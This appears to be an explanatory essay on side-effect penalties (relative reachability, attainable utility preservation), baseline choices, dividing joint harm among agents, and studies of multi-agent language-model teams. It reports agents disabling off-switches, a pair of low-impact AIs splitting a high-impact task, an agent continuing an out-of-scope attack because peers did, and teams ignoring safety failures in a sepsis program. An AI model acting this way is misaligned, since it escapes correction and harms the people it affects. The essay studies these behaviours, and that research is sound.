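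Whether splitting makes a judge more accurate depends on what the designer splits. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges to identify answers that left out half of a reference answer. Judges that checked each claim in the answer separately were 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate than judges that assessed the answer as a whole, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. Judges that looked in the answer for each claim from the reference were 12 to 21 points more accurate than the whole-answer judges and used about 28% more tokens. The test favoured this last method because Zhang had made the incomplete answers by removing half of the reference's content. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, checking each claim in the answer worked at least as well as judging the answer as a whole.

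## Side effects and safety limits that belong to the whole world state

A rubric can miss a bad mistake in an answer because nobody wrote a criterion for it. A task reward has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it covers a few features of the world and gives all the others zero weight. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its path to save a second. Here the whole is the state of the world, and the parts are the agent's actions.

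Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so researchers have looked for general measures of how much an agent changes the world, called impact measures. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a measure from the task reward r:

total reward = r − β·d(current state; baseline state),

where d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets how much that matters. The baseline is the state the world would otherwise be in, so the penalty resembles a contribution score with a minus sign. But it does not need G, because it counts changes of many kinds without asking which ones people care about. With a suitable β, saving one second is not worth a broken vase, but a large reward for making an omelette is worth some broken eggs.

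### Measuring lost options

One simple choice for d measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Let the reachability R(x; y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y. If γ is 0.9 and getting from x to y takes three steps, R is 0.73. If y can't be reached from x, R is 0. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(current; baseline). It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

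Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states s:

d = (1/number of states)·Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a robot receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move, and a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right. The robot can push it back, but then stands on the other side of the box, so even this route makes the exact starting state unreachable.

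Suppose the routes take 5 and 7 moves, and the robot and box have 100 possible arrangements, all of them reachable at the start. After a push to the right, 90 are still reachable, and after a push down, 30 are. If distance doesn't matter (γ = 1), β is 10 and the robot pays once for its push, the totals are as follows:

| Route | Task reward | With unreachability | With relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
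| Push down | 45 | 45 − 10 = 35 | 45 − 7 = 38 |
| Push right | 43 | 43 − 10 = 33 | 43 − 1 = 42 |

Only relative reachability makes the robot choose the safer route, and only when β is between 3.3 and 430. Above 430, the robot does better by standing still. In the real experiment, agents using relative reachability behaved almost optimally, while those using unreachability pushed the box into the corner.

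Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Their concern was that designers often get a reward wrong and correct it later, by which time the agent may have made the correct goal impossible. The designer therefore gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the return it could get by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that reward as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

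penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

reward = r(s, a) − λ·penalty(s, a) ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing).

Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, and the agent could get 10, 10 and 5 from them after doing nothing, but 10, 4 and 6 after some action. The sizes of the changes add up to 0 + 6 + 1 = 7, and dividing by 25, the total after doing nothing, gives a penalty of 0.28. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, this subtracts 0.19 from the action's task reward.

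The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the correct one. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They argue that this works because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others, as spilling paint ruins every goal that requires a clean floor. AUP also takes less computation. Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, or 10,000 values for 100 states, whereas AUP learns one value function for each auxiliary reward.

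AUP also penalises increases in what the agent could achieve. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling its off-switch raises nearly every Qᵢ, and a penalty on decreases alone would allow that. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising increases can also hinder desirable changes.

### Three baselines and their faults

The result also depends on the baseline, and each of the three main candidates can lead to strange behaviour.

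The first candidate for the baseline is the starting state. It works if only the agent changes things, but otherwise it gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and eating the sushi is irreversible. With this baseline, agents penalised by relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

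Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted removes that problem, since the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it can lead the agent to undo the benefits of its own task. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. If the penalty is 2 per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can avoid almost 30 in penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, and it keeps the 50. An agent rewarded for curing a patient would have the same incentive to let the patient die after collecting the reward.

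The third candidate, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for a change only once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. However, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the agent isn't penalized for the break, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step. Over several steps, the baseline also violates the independence condition on baselines, because it depends on the agent's earlier actions.

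The usual fix is to simulate both branches further into the future, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compare the results. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty for disabling an off-switch is only 1 under the one-step comparison, because an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next. Comparing with an actual shutdown would make the penalty 250 at their discount rate.

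Doing nothing is not always a safe default. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so an agent judged against that default would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "follow the road" as a better default, but admit that such defaults are hard to define in general.

Turner and colleagues tested several combinations in five gridworlds. A method passed if its agent avoided pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

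| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction throughout | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction throughout | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

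Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized increases. The choice of baseline and penalty therefore seems to matter more than the difference between the two measures.

These results show which incentives each design creates, but they come from tiny worlds. In the table, the agents with a penalty planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of their surroundings. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

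### What researchers have tested since 2025

Language-model agents work in offices and code repositories, where nobody can calculate reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces each Qᵢ with a score from an overseer, such as a smaller model, and adjusts the penalty's weight after each observed violation. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the violation rate closely matched the target. This supports comparing actions with a cautious default, but the penalty now covers only what the overseers can detect.

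A measure of the whole state also requires predicting what an action will change, which current models do poorly. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on predicting how simulated environments respond to actions. On 32 questions about how side effects spread, the models were right only 38% of the time. Every model also did worse when an action changed something not named in the action than when it changed nothing.

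Side effects remain common even when agents complete their tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 office tasks and checked for changes that the user had not authorised. It found such changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A score based only on task completion would rate those successful runs as highly as the ones without unauthorised changes. These changes were most common when requests were ambiguous, but the rate was still 8.4% on tasks that were difficult for other reasons, such as links between files or tools.

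An explicit penalty can reduce harm but also make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced the share of favours in trap scenarios that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the agents who asked for them fell by the same amount. Automatic feedback about which code had broken later tests seemed to help agents find safer ways to do a favour instead of declining it.

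### Individual limits and joint harm

All of these measures limit one agent, but a designer may care about the total effect of many. Suppose the world can tolerate 50 units of some harm, and each of 100 agents is allowed to cause one unit. Every agent can stay within its limit while the total reaches 100.

If harm is additive, the designer can fix this by limiting each agent to half a unit, provided the designer knows the number of agents and nobody adds more agents. With 200 agents, the limit has to fall to a quarter of a unit.

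Dividing a harm limit among the parts doesn't work when the harm comes from their combination. One robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor may bother nobody, but two together block it. Each robot causes no harm alone, so each would meet even an individual limit of zero.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe a case in which they want such a combination. They were looking for a way to make a very powerful AI safe even if its goal was crude, such as making paperclips. Their utility function is

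U = u − μR,

where u rewards the goal, R penalises impact and μ sets the balance. The baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. One version of R uses millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai, and measures how much the AI's activation changes their probabilities. An AI that took over the world would disturb many of them at once.

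R also rules out large benefits. A designer could lower μ until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

They therefore imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth has an enormous impact. But suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, each supply one coordinate. Alice's utility function counts only the case in which Bob is off. In that case the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses anyway, so Alice can give the correct x-coordinate with almost no impact. Bob does the same for the y-coordinate. In fact both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

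This design is appealing because people decide in advance which large effect to allow, by choosing how to split the task. Each AI's penalty still covers anything dangerous it could do alone, such as escaping or hiding something harmful in its coordinate. The design fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other, because each would then see that the other is on but have to act as if it were off.

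The example is also a warning, because each AI's penalty would be just as low if the laser were aimed at a city. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, but call this a patch rather than a general solution. Indifference might stop AIs from deliberately dividing a harmful plan among themselves, but it can't prevent harm they cause without planning it. In the asteroid example, a similar indifference is what makes the joint effect possible.

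Measuring each agent's impact with the others present would catch the laser, but it misses other cases. Suppose two factories each release enough poison to kill every fish in a river. If the full harm in both examples is 10, the penalties are as follows:

| Case | Harm from one alone | Harm from both | Penalty for each, other absent | Penalty for each, other present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser aimed at a city | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
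| Two poisonous factories | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

These are complements and substitutes again, with harm in place of value. Neither comparison works for both cases. Shapley values would assign 5 to each participant in either case, which adds up to the real harm. But calculating them requires evaluating the joint outcome first.

### Dividing a joint penalty among agents

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) still listed side effects in multi-agent settings as an open question. By 2024, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues had a method in which agents learned to reduce joint side effects by solving a shared optimisation problem. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) reports that this problem becomes intractable for large teams.

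Rustagi and Saisubramanian's own method, RECON, has four steps:

1. Each robot works out the best way to do its own task, ignoring side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty P for what the robots would do together.
3. The monitor divides P among the robots according to blame.
4. Each robot plans again, using its share of the penalty to choose among the plans that are best for its task.

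To calculate blame, the monitor asks how low each robot could have brought the penalty by changing only the features it controls that affect the harm, such as the size of its shelf. If robot i could have lowered the penalty to mᵢ, and the highest possible penalty is P*, its blame before scaling is

bᵢ = ½·(P* + P − mᵢ),

plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Its share of the penalty is P·bᵢ ÷ (b₁ + … + bₙ), so the shares always add up to P.

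Suppose two robots block a corridor, and both P and P* are 10. The first could have carried a smaller shelf and lowered the penalty to 4, while the second had no alternative. Their blame is ½·(10 + 6) = 8 and ½·(10 + 0) = 5, so their shares are 6.2 and 3.8. The first robot has more reason to change its plan, as intended, but the second still gets 38% of a penalty it couldn't prevent.

Making the shares add up to the joint penalty is useful here. In the simulations, harm grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, because an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse. If the joint penalty for N robots is ln(N + 1), ten robots incur 2.40, and removing one lowers this by only 0.10. Difference rewards would penalize the ten robots by a total of 0.95, less than half of the harm they cause together.

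In three simulated domains, RECON reduced side effects more than the other methods Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested. They also used two real robots, whose routes made some side effects unavoidable, to test a version that generalises to new situations. This version cut the share of harmful states from 40.3% to 10.3%, compared with 38.9% for a modified difference reward. The modified reward compares the penalty with the worst one a robot could have caused, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary difference rewards.

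Under RECON, robots always prioritize their own tasks, however much harm remains, so it is not a safety limit. It also requires a monitor that can already identify harmful combinations, and tasks that don't depend on each other. Those assumptions are reasonable in a warehouse with a known corridor, but they exclude the unforeseen side effects that impact measures were meant to catch.

### Groups of well-behaved language models

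Developers train language models to behave well individually, but a group of such models may not behave well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Harmony between agents is not enough, because they can collude by cooperating in ways that people don't want.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment does not generally compose: aligned systems can form a harmful group, and an aligned group can still do harm through its effects on institutions. The laser and corridor examples show that good individual behaviour cannot guarantee a good result, but they don't show how often real groups fail. Großmann also cautions that a harmful outcome does not prove any system was misaligned, because a well-aligned system can cause harm by accident.

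Großmann cites a real incident from 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added "peers doing it. We should continue". The remark suggests that the group influenced the agent, but not that the agent would have behaved well alone.

Controlled comparisons give better evidence. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single models and to teams of the same model. Ten tasks involved writing business proposals for situations where real companies had faced legal action, such as a bank seeking higher profits from loans. The other two involved writing software. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. The researchers measured ethics by how closely the results followed the model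 developer's published rules or by the harm the software would do.

Single models sometimes refused to write a proposal, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single model scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a scale from 1 to 7. Leaving out refusals reduced the gap to 2.27, so most of it came from the proposals themselves. In the teams, willing agents stopped emailing those that refused, so the final proposal left out their objections. A language model graded the proposals, but people who rated 74 of them without knowing whether a team or a single model wrote them found the same gap.

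In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), one model or a team of nine had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the 95% target. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The models therefore couldn't meet both targets and had to choose between safety and cost.

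| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about −59 points |

The most capable model had the largest gap on this task but the smallest of the five on another. A designer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of its members, or even from tests of the team on a different task.

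Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. A project manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each coder. Whether the program misses too many sepsis cases depends on the finished program as a whole, and no coder's module included checking for this. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program for safety failures and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they found.

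Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and making one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any module. With both measures, the teams caught about as many cases as single agents did.

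These two studies share several authors and some tasks. Both use tasks in which safety conflicts with a business goal, so they don't show how large the gap is in ordinary work. They also compare teams with single agents, whose behaviour may be far from perfect.

Other experiments have found that the preferences of individual models can be a poor guide to what a group of them will do, even without a division of labour. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of 24 models had to agree on one of two words, and some settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a similar effect with opinions in groups of 50. A group that favoured one view when it started evenly divided could settle on the opposite view if enough members held that view at the start.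 For the same pair of opinions, this happened with one model but not with another. Neither experiment measured harm.
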